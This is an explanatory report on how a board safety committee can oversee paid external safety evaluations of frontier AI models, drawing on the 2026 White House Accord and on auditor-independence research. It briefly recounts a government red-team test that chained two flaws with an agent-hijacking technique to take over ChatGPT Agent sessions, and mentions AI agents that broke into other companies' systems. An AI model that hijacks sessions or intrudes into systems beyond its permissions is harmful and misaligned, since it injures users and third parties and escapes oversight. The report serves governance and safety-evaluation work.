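# Board oversight of safety evaluations performed by external contractors a developer pays

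## What a board oversees when a developer pays for safety evaluations

A safety evaluation of an AI system tests what the system can do, what it tends to do, or whether the safeguards around it work. Developers, the companies that train and release the most capable ("frontier") models, run many of these tests themselves. They also bring in outsiders, because a company's own assessment of its product is weak evidence. Until recently, a developer's technical staff mostly handled this outside work with a small number of research organisations and government institutes. In September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed an accord with the US president under which a committee of each company's board of directors is to oversee the work, although the committee usually does not arrange the tests itself.

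### Who hires the evaluator and who hears from it

Management, meaning the chief executive and other executives, runs the developer day to day. The board of directors oversees management and can replace it. Some board members are independent directors, who have no job at the company and no material business tie to it. A safety committee is a small group of independent directors to whom the board has delegated oversight of safety evaluations. The evaluator is the outside organisation that does the testing. It may be a firm, a nonprofit or a public body, and it may or may not receive money from the developer.

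The board formally has authority over the evaluator through management, but the evaluator normally deals with management. Executives or their staff pick the evaluator, agree what it will test, give it access to the systems, pay any fee and read the findings first. A director may learn of a result only when an executive includes it in the papers for a meeting. Management's control can extend further, as in OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four outside research organisations. In many cases the company approves the individual members of the research teams and chooses which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). For one of the four, Goodfire, the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

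It makes sense for management to run the evaluation process because it has the engineers who can set up access and knows what is about to ship. But this puts the people being evaluated in charge of the evaluation, and some of them want the model released by a certain date. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal commentary, reasonably argues that an evaluator the company hires and pays can still do a meaningful review, but that its credibility will depend on what protects its independence and on the scope of the work. Other industries have had the same conflict of interest for decades, and researchers there have partly measured how payment affects findings.

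### Tests, embedded assessments and audits

People use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely, so a committee can easily approve one kind of work and believe that it has bought another.

The most familiar kind of evaluation tests a model's capabilities or safeguards around the time of release. The evaluator gets a model or product for a limited period, sets it tasks or attacks it, and reports the results. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes one such test, carried out in July 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The team had early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker,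 but when it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

CAISI is a public body, so this example doesn't have the payment problem, though a paid contractor can do the same sort of test. The attack also came after the product was out, so it wasn't strictly a pre-release test. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to let CAISI examine new models before their public release, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

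An embedded assessment places outside staff inside the developer, with access to internal systems. They can examine material that a tester with only the finished model never sees, such as training data and monitoring records. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, is sending a team of six for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Embedded evaluations are new, and OpenAI has conceded that they have no standards yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

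In an audit of safety practices, an auditor uses non-public evidence to check what a company claims and does against stated criteria. Suppose a developer claims that its staff review every alarm from its AI agent monitoring system within 24 hours. An auditor would draw a sample of alarms from the logs, compare the alarm and review times, ask the reviewers what they did about each alarm, and report how many missed the limit. The auditor does not need to test a model. Commercial firms have an interest in this market. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment company, sells accredited AI assurance services, and its chief executive has published an opinion piece in *Schellman CEO* about what she calls a giant loophole in the September accord (Desai, 2026).

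The difference between a test and an audit matters when a committee reviews the results. A test may show that an attack succeeds half the time, while an audit in the same week shows that the security team followed its procedures exactly. Both findings can be correct, so a committee that had ordered only the audit would not know about the attack.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", brought boards into the oversight of safety evaluations. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) Trump and six executives signed it on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories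 as five chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign. Later reports name SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, as ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* explains.

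Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text. Each company commits itself to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The named areas are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, along with models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
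2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. The company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors and evaluators. It oversees their work and ensures that the company fixes the issues they identify.

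The document, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force. Ignoring it carries no penalty, no agency supervises it, and the government issues no certificate for following it. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and some state and EU laws already bind developers separately.

The one-page text leaves out most of what a committee needs. According to National Law Review, it does not define an independent auditor, require any qualification or testing method, set a reporting standard or require anything to be published. It also has no rules on payment, who picks the evaluator or what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The committee's role begins when reports arrive, so a company could let management choose the evaluator, write the scope and negotiate the fee, and still comply with the wording.

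In the third layer, the outsider assesses whether controls are operating "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designs a filter to stop nine in ten dangerous requests and it does, the filter is operating as intended. Nobody has the job of asking whether nine in ten is good enough unless the company or the committee adds that question to the contract. The outsider can also be an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could plausibly offer a test, an embedded assessment or an audit as its third layer. OpenAI has already presented its four embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the Accord.

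On 3 December 2026, the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report published by CNA, quotes the White House statement.

| Date | What the companies are to do | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Agreed |
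| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord | "Will aim to" |

Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. The auditor's hiring date falls while those auditing standards are still in development and a month before the date for the minimum standards. It is also a month before the target date for the committee's meeting, which is the weakest commitment in the table. A board could move faster and have its committee choose the auditor in December. If it follows the calendar, management will probably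 have chosen the auditor before the directors meet, and their first task will be to review a contract they had no part in. The wording has also changed from "partner with" to "hire", which makes a paid relationship the likely default.

### How a board works, and what it can't see

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose corporate governance principles many countries use as a reference, says boards should guide strategy, monitor managers' performance, prevent conflicts of interest and oversee risk management, and that directors need to exercise "objective and independent judgement" to do so. Directors do this work part-time, in a handful of meetings. The *Corporate Governance* page of Frontera Energy, an energy company unconnected to AI, describes a common arrangement in which the board meets at least four times a year, and more often if needed. The independent directors also meet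 without management at each regular meeting.

A committee that meets only four times a year goes about three months between meetings. A developer can finish, test and release a model in that time, so the committee may learn of a bad result only after the release. The committee has to be able to meet at short notice, and someone has to have the duty to call a meeting.

Getting information is the harder problem for a board. Directors don't run the tests or read the logs, so they depend on what management sends them. This is usually a summary written by executives who know which decision they want the board to make. The summary can mislead directors even if no one lies, for example when management cuts a twelve-page report to two slides and leaves out a page of serious caveats.

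Boards deal with both problems by delegating to committees, which are smaller, can meet more often and can learn one subject well. The Accord's fourth layer most resembles the audit committee. At Frontera, that committee monitors the company's audits and the preparation of its financial statements. It also meets the outside auditors without management, which gives the directors a source of facts that management has not edited.

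Safety committees of this kind existed before the Accord. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee with the power to delay a model's release until it met certain safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch news report. That power goes beyond what the Accord's signatories promised for their committees, but a committee can use it effectively only if it knows about the problems that warrant a delay.

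### Appetite, tolerance and what remains

To judge whether a finding is bad enough to stop a release, a committee needs a standard that predates the finding. Risk managers have a few terms for such standards.

Risk appetite is the kinds and total amount of risk that a board says the company will accept, expressed mostly in words. A board might accept some risk that a model embarrasses the company but almost no risk that it helps somebody build a weapon. Risk tolerance is the measurable level of one particular risk that the company has said it will not go beyond. An exceedance occurs when measured or estimated risk is above that level. A mitigation is anything that lowers the risk, such as a better safeguard, a limit on who gets access or a later release date. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation.

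The ChatGPT Agent case, with an invented tolerance, can show how these fit together. Suppose the board had decided that no known attack may take over a user's session in more than 1 attempt in 100. CAISI's attack worked in about 50 in 100, an exceedance by a factor of 50. Suppose management then repairs the flaws and asks for a retest, in which the attack works in 2 attempts in 100. The mitigation has removed 96% of the successful attacks, but the residual risk is still twice the tolerance. An executive could truthfully report the 96% reduction, and a director who hears only that figure will probably approve the product. A director who also asks for the residual risk has to decide whether to hold the product back or openly change the limit.

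### The order of the committee's tasks

A safety committee that starts from nothing first needs written authority to commission an evaluation and receive the results directly, along with a budget to pay for it. It can then choose an evaluator and arrange the payment so that the fee doesn't depend on a favorable result. Next, it settles the scope and the contract, which fix what the evaluator may see, whom it may talk to and what it may publish. The committee should set risk tolerances before it sees any results, since it is tempting to set a limit just above a known result. When the report arrives, the committee judges what conclusions the tests can support and compares the findings with the tolerances. If the findings exceed a tolerance, it decides which mitigations are enough and whether the release waits for them. It then decides whom to tell outside the company.

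## How payment can affect an evaluator's findings

An evaluator paid by the company it tests has a conflict of interest, because it owes accurate findings to everyone who relies on its report but also wants the client to hire it again. The worst outcome is fraud, which is probably rare. But the developer also decides who does the evaluation, what they look at and what happens to the report, and these ordinary decisions can change the result even when everyone involved tells the truth.

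### Decisions that move a result

The developer starts by choosing an evaluator. Researchers who study credit ratings, the grades that agencies give to borrowers, call one version of this choice "rating shopping." A company approaches several agencies and hires the one that offers the best grade. According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), grades then come out too high even if no agency has given in to a conflict of interest, because the agencies make honest errors and the company picks an agency that erred in its favor.

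A developer that can pick the most favorable of several results will tend to get one that is too favorable, even if each evaluator is right on average. If the evaluators' errors follow a bell curve, the most favorable of two results will be off by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, the most favorable of three by 0.85 and the most favorable of five by 1.16. Suppose a safeguard lets through 10% of dangerous requests and the estimates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A developer that picks the most favorable of five results will then get a figure of about 6.5% on average. Developers don't usually see finished results before signing a contract, but they do see past reports and proposed methods, and they remember which evaluators pressed hardest last time, so a weaker form of this selection is still possible.

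The developer can also affect the findings by narrowing the scope, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. Suppose it asks for a test of its chat product but leaves out the version that can run programs and browse the web. The evaluator may correctly report that the chat product gives an attacker little help. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. The contracts are mostly one-offs, and the public rarely sees their terms.

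Time and access matter because much safety testing is a search for flaws. A team with a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw each day will find it in 23% of five-day tests and 64% of twenty-day tests. A five-day team that misses it will truthfully report that it found nothing. If CAISI had stopped work on ChatGPT Agent a little earlier, it might have reported two harmless bugs. Interviews are also a form of access, so a developer that picks the interviewees, as OpenAI often can, limits what the evaluator learns.

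A client has good reasons to read a report before it is final, such as correcting mistakes and protecting trade secrets, but it can also use the review to ask for gentler wording. New York's banking regulator, the Department of Financial Services, dealt with two cases of this sort, both involving consultants that banks had hired and paid to write reports the regulator would read. In 2014 it found that PwC, an accounting firm, had softened a report on Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ at the bank's request. The report concerned payments that might have broken US sanctions, and regulators were going to rely on it. In 2015 the department accused Promontory, a consultancy, of a similar lack of independence in its work for Standard Chartered, which Promontory disputed before it settled.

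A developer that controls publication can influence what outsiders believe without changing the wording of any report. If it commissions six tests and releases only the three with the results it prefers, the overall picture may be wrong even though each published report is accurate. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders usually can't tell from public information whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings.

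The last decision is whether to hire the evaluator again. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reviews research on financial auditors, whom companies hire to check their accounts. Clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Some auditors also charge little for a first audit to build a relationship that will be profitable later, and some evidence suggests that this makes them more willing to go along with the client. A large firm may be able to lose any one client without much harm, but the career of the partner responsible for that client depends heavily on keeping it.

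Most AI evaluators are small. In a 2025 opinion piece, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie warn that many depend directly on money from the companies they assess. They add that staff who came from a developer may still own its shares, and that staff may hope to work there later. They also write that research on financial auditing shows such incentives "systematically bias findings" in management's favor. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues made a weaker claim in 2006. They had only indirect evidence that the client's power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality, and they called the evidence on large consulting fees controversial.

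### Bias that the evaluator doesn't notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that most professionals are unaware of how payment influences their conclusions, so even honest people may not be able to resist it. They call this process moral seduction, in which pressures to slant a conclusion build gradually while the person still feels objective. People with a stake in an answer look for evidence that supports it, and when they can't ignore contrary evidence, they examine it more harshly.

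Two parts of the argument apply closely to safety evaluation. The first is that people are more careful about proposing a self-serving answer than about approving one that somebody else has proposed. An evaluator that reviews a developer's own safety case is approving an answer, whereas one that runs its own tests has to produce it. The second is that small concessions can escalate. In the article's hypothetical example, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. The client goes slightly further in the second year, when an objection would raise the question of why the auditor said nothing before. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are hiding their past practices together. The article offers this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed after overstating its profits.

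*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment with 139 working auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's accounts complied. Half of them read a line in their instructions saying that the company had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor, even though no money changed hands and nobody had to face the client.

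The difference would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 if the instruction had no effect, so this single experiment provides only decent evidence. When the same auditors put their own values on the items, the gap ran in the same direction but was not statistically significant. However, the setting should have made the auditors careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen after a conviction shut the firm down.

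In two further experiments, the researchers asked members of the public to advise a buyer or seller on the price of a company and then privately estimate its value. In the first, advisers earned a bonus if their private estimate was close to that of a panel of accounting and finance professors. The advisers' private estimates still favoured the side they had advised, so the researchers concluded that people believed their biased figures. If a director asks evaluators whether they felt any pressure, they may therefore sincerely say no even though their judgement has shifted.

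### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct evidence on changing who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons each year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

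Many auditors in the scheme can't have been taking all the measurements for the price they were paid. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 for a textile plant, the most common kind. Yet the scheme had safeguards that a board committee might well think sufficient. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

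The study covered all 473 plants in two regions that qualified for audits. The researchers placed 233 of them in a treatment group at random and left the other 240 as a control group, which went on choosing and paying its auditors as before. Over two years, 2009 and 2010, the treatment plants had a different arrangement:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
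- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where or when.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

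Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of control plants. The researchers then had two readings of the same pollutants from both groups, one from the auditor and one from a college that had no reason to please the plant.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid from a pool and rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
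| Rechecked readings in that same range | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors than recheckers found a pollutant within the limit (all pollutants) | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the recheckers found that 59% did. Many auditors seem to have made up readings that would pass without looking suspiciously good. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them, as the first two rows show.

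Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year), so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked at a treatment plant. A few dishonest firms, or better firms joining the new scheme, would not easily explain this difference. In the smaller set of plants with rechecks, the firms' readings also came closer to the truth under the new arrangement, but that difference could have been chance.

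Pollution also fell at the treatment plants. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of this difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the extremes. The dirtiest plants made the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The researchers explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so accurate reports reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them.

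The researchers introduced the arrangement as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, pooled pay, rechecks and the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect by itself. But every treatment plant got the bonus at the same time, so that comparison isn't experimental. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked their readings, and rechecks would do little if plants could still reward leniency with the next contract. If a board copied only the pooled payment and let management keep choosing the evaluator, it would be using an arrangement that the Gujarat experiment didn't test.

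### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies offer a natural comparison, because they once charged the investors who used their ratings and later began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's made the switch in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so for four years only Moody's charged issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after 1974.

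While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they matched Moody's. The increase occurred among bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, as a conflict of interest would predict. If Standard & Poor's had become more lenient in general, its ratings of other bonds would probably have risen too.

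Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switches and also compares ratings with borrowers' defaults. After agencies began charging issuers, their predictions of default became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that charged investors. On this reading, Standard & Poor's raised its ratings because it knew more about the borrowers. A company paying for a rating is plausibly more willing to share its financial records, and such access would matter for AI evaluators as well.

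The findings of later studies are harder to attribute to agencies knowing their clients better. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, studied bonds built from bundles of mortgages and other loans. After accounting for many measures of credit risk, they found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, especially on very complex deals. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied companies whose loans become more expensive when their rating falls. Agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade these companies when a downgrade would raise their borrowing costs, especially when the company was one of the agency's most profitable clients. Knowing a borrower well is no reason to delay a downgrade because it would raise the borrower's costs. The pattern also continued after recent legal settlements between the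 agencies and the US government.

Charging someone other than the company being rated doesn't necessarily remove the pressure on the rater. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an experiment in which people who rated companies for a paying investor leaned towards ratings that suited that investor's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice it. The researchers call this preliminary evidence. It suggests that a payer's known preference can influence a rating whether the payer is an investor or the rated company.

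### Reasons to expect honest work from a paid evaluator

Paid evaluators have reasons to be accurate. An evaluator that approves a model shortly before it causes serious harm could lose its other clients, and a reputation for rigor is worth money. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation is probably a stronger incentive where a few well-known firms dominate a market, and they cite some evidence that even in Gujarat the more accurate auditors could charge more. But they don't think reputation is enough, because in their view recent US history suggests that even very concentrated markets fail to keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

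Arthur Andersen had one of the most valuable reputations in accounting and an internal Professional Standards Group meant to hold its auditors to the highest standards. According to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, the firm's top management overruled that group's recommendations on Enron. They explain this partly by timing, since a displeased client can leave this year, whereas a lawsuit or scandal may come many years later or never. They also found the research inconclusive on whether larger audit firms resist pressure better.

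Professional norms look stronger than the psychology might suggest. In the 2010 experiment, auditors who believed that the company had hired them still rejected its accounts 71% of the time, and the conflict shifted their judgement by only 8 percentage points. AI evaluators have less institutional support than accountants, who have written rules, licences and a body that inspects their work. AI evaluation has few agreed methods and, so far, no equivalent inspector.

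Competition among evaluators improves their findings only if the buyer wants accuracy. Plants in Gujarat wanted a report that would pass, so auditors competed on price and did less measuring. A client who wants to hear about problems before release would reward different firms. This is one argument for letting a safety committee choose the evaluator, in addition to using payment models that try to separate the fee from the findings. The argument depends on directors wanting to hear bad news more than executives do, which isn't guaranteed if the directors also hope for a successful launch.

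The best argument for paid work is probably that it gives evaluators better evidence. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and products. Outsiders working this way can't see the conditions under which a developer ran its own tests, but a contractor inside the company can read the logs. A somewhat biased evaluator with access to the real records may learn more than a fully independent one who has only public information. However, an evaluator can have access without being paid by the developer. CAISI, a public body, had early access to ChatGPT Agent.

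### Whether AI evaluators serve the developers

The harshest criticism of AI evaluators concerns developers' control over access to models much more than fees. It comes from an adviser to ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants a ban on superintelligent AI, in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*. The main targets are Apollo Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The adviser says these organisations test models for free, at the expense of taxpayers and donors, and that developers still have more power because they decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. Insiders reportedly told the adviser that they couldn't publicly criticise a developer without losing access to its models.

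The essay also lists people who have moved between developers and evaluators, and some who once shared a house. The worry is that evaluators share the developers' assumptions, care what their friends at the companies think, and may want to work there one day. Another complaint is that evaluation requires outsiders to show that a model is dangerous, when the developer ought to show that it is safe.

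Readers who defended the evaluators argued that few people have the expertise, so some movement between companies and evaluators is unavoidable, as it is between banks and financial regulators. They said critics should judge evaluators by what they do rather than by whom they have lived with. They also argued that laws requiring outside testing need organisations that already know how to do it, and one commenter pointed out that the EU's code of practice for AI developers now calls for external evaluations. The reader who objected most strongly to the guilt by association thought the fear of losing access was a much better criticism.

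The evaluators have conceded part of the criticism. In an interview quoted in the essay, METR's chief executive said that its work up to then had not provided "meaningful oversight". Confidentiality agreements had left METR without formal permission to alert anyone to its concerns. The AI Security Institute states that its tests are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to declare any system "safe". These statements support the criticism about access better than the anonymous insiders' claims do, because the evaluators had no obvious reason to play down their own influence. They don't show that anyone changed a finding to please a developer.

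### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Nobody appears to have run an experiment like the one in Gujarat on AI evaluators, assigning them to developers at random or changing who pays them, and then comparing the findings. Duflo and colleagues believe that all markets for outside audits share the same core problem, but they warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. A committee can reasonably expect the bias to run in the same direction, but it can't assume that the 80% figure applies to AI evaluators.

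Many auditors in Gujarat apparently skipped measurements altogether, so there was a lot to improve. Nothing comparable has come to light about the established AI evaluators, so changing who pays them might help less. However, a second team in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, typically ten days later, and show that the first reading was wrong. AI evaluations may be harder to check this way, because two competent teams testing the same model may get different results if one put more effort into elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full capabilities. An evaluator can stop early for legitimate reasons, and a recheck may not reveal whether the client's wishes influenced that decision. Efing and Hau found larger favors in complex deals, which suggests that this kind of ambiguity makes the problem worse.

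Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could close them. The Accord has no such penalties, so an accurate report on a signatory's controls may change nothing unless a law or the company's own board attaches a consequence to it.

The biggest difference between Gujarat's auditors and AI evaluators is what they stand to lose. The auditors depended on plants for their fees, while some of the best-known AI evaluators take no fee for much of their work and depend on developers for access. If a safety committee took over the payments but management still decided who gets the model, for how long and what they may publish, an evaluator that never relied on the fee would be under the same pressure as before.

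## Giving a board committee the power to commission evaluations

To commission an evaluation without management's consent, a safety committee must be able to order the test, pay an evaluator, get the evaluator access, and receive the results directly. Management can stall the evaluation at any of these steps it still controls.

### What the committee needs

A board committee has only the powers that the board delegates to it, so it needs a written mandate saying that it may commission evaluations on its own decision. If the mandate only lets it "review" or "oversee" evaluations, the committee can read what management sends, but a company lawyer could reasonably say that it has no authority to order a test.

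The committee also needs a budget it can spend without an executive's approval. Suppose the board gives it $5 million a year, but company rules require the finance chief's signature on any contract above $250,000. The committee would then need that approval for almost every serious evaluation. Its chair should be able to sign contracts up to the full budget.

A committee that can hire an evaluator must also have the sole right to dismiss it. If executives can end the contract, an evaluator that has started to find something worrying has a strong reason to keep them happy. For the same reason, the evaluator should send its drafts to the committee no later than it sends them to management. The committee should also meet the evaluator without executives present, because an evaluator is unlikely to complain about an obstructive research team while the head of that team is listening.

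Few directors can tell whether 50 attempts at an attack were enough or whether a test used an outdated version of the model, so the committee needs a technical adviser who works for neither management nor the evaluator. One experienced person working part-time could help a lot.

The power to give evaluators access is probably the hardest to secure. Delaware law lets a director inspect company records for a purpose reasonably related to the job, but that doesn't give an outside evaluator a login to an unreleased model or time with the engineer who trained it. The board has to order management to provide both by a deadline. Management can fairly object that every outsider with access adds some risk of a leak. The security team can therefore set working conditions, such as requiring evaluators to use company laptops in company offices, as long as it can't block the evaluation.

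A committee with these powers could waste money or delay a good product, and its part-time members know less than the executives. But management can still arrange most tests. The committee needs its own power mainly when it doubts what it has been told, or when nobody has run a test it thinks necessary.

### The audit committee as a model

US law already gives a board's audit committee most of these powers over financial audits. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 301 makes the committee "directly responsible" for appointing, paying and overseeing the firm that audits the company's accounts. The auditor reports directly to the committee, which also settles disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting.

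Other parts of section 301 make this workable. Committee members can't take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay them and the auditor whatever the committee considers appropriate. The committee must also set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, put these requirements into Rule 10A-3, which bars stock exchanges from listing companies that don't meet them. Separate auditor independence rules restrict what else the audit firm can sell the company.

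Section 301 covers only financial audits, so a board that wants the same arrangement for safety evaluations has to write it into the committee's charter. Even then, an evaluator who can't get access has much less leverage than an auditor. A listed company has to file audited accounts, so an auditor who can't see the records can cause it immediate trouble by refusing to approve them. A developer can usually release a model without an outside evaluator's approval.

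Special committees are a second model. A board sets one up for a single matter in which executives or a controlling shareholder have a conflict of interest, such as a buyout by the controlling shareholder. In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court said judges would defer to such a buyout only if, among other conditions, the special committee was free to choose its own advisers and could refuse the deal for good.

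OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days. A special committee of the board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. An AI developer's directors can evidently hire an outsider to examine its chief executive. A safety evaluator, however, needs the model and the computing power to run it, in addition to the documents and interviews that lawyers use.

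### Who chooses the auditor in practice

The law gave audit committees the choice of auditor, but executives kept much of their influence. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed 30 audit partners and managers for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010). The auditors thought committees had become more active, expert and powerful, but many described management as the driving force when a company hired or dropped its auditor.

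*How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?* (Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues, 2013) is a field study of a large company choosing a new auditor. The board committee had formal authority over the choice, but management strongly influenced the process, and the competing firms worked hard to show executives how responsive they would be.

Studies using larger data sets have found similar patterns. *Management Influence on Auditor Selection* (Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2015) found that companies changing auditors were more likely to choose a firm where one of their executives had once worked. It also found signs that these auditors were less independent afterwards. *Who's Really in Charge?* (Beck and Mauldin, 2014) found that during the recession that began in 2007, audit fees fell more at companies with a powerful finance chief and less at those with a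 powerful audit committee.

This evidence is not conclusive, because interviews record impressions, one company may be unusual, and executives may pick their old firm because they know it does good work. The auditors' own accounts also suggest that the law improved matters. But a committee with the right to appoint can easily end up only approving the candidate management proposes. This is more likely with AI evaluators, because directors know less about them than audit committees know about the big accounting firms.

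### What Delaware courts expect of a board

Many large US companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The directors' duty of oversight is known as the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million to resolve charges that included illegally paying doctors to refer patients. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that informs them whether the company is obeying the law.

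The Delaware Supreme Court later held that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Both require bad faith, so directors who made an honest but poor attempt usually avoid liability.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that the duty can still have force. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, recalled all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholder who sued, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring management to report on it. Management had received warnings about contamination for years, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them.

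The company replied that it followed food safety regulations and that managers updated the board on operations. The court didn't think that was enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board itself had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it. The court let the lawsuit go ahead, assuming the shareholder's claims were true without deciding whether they were.

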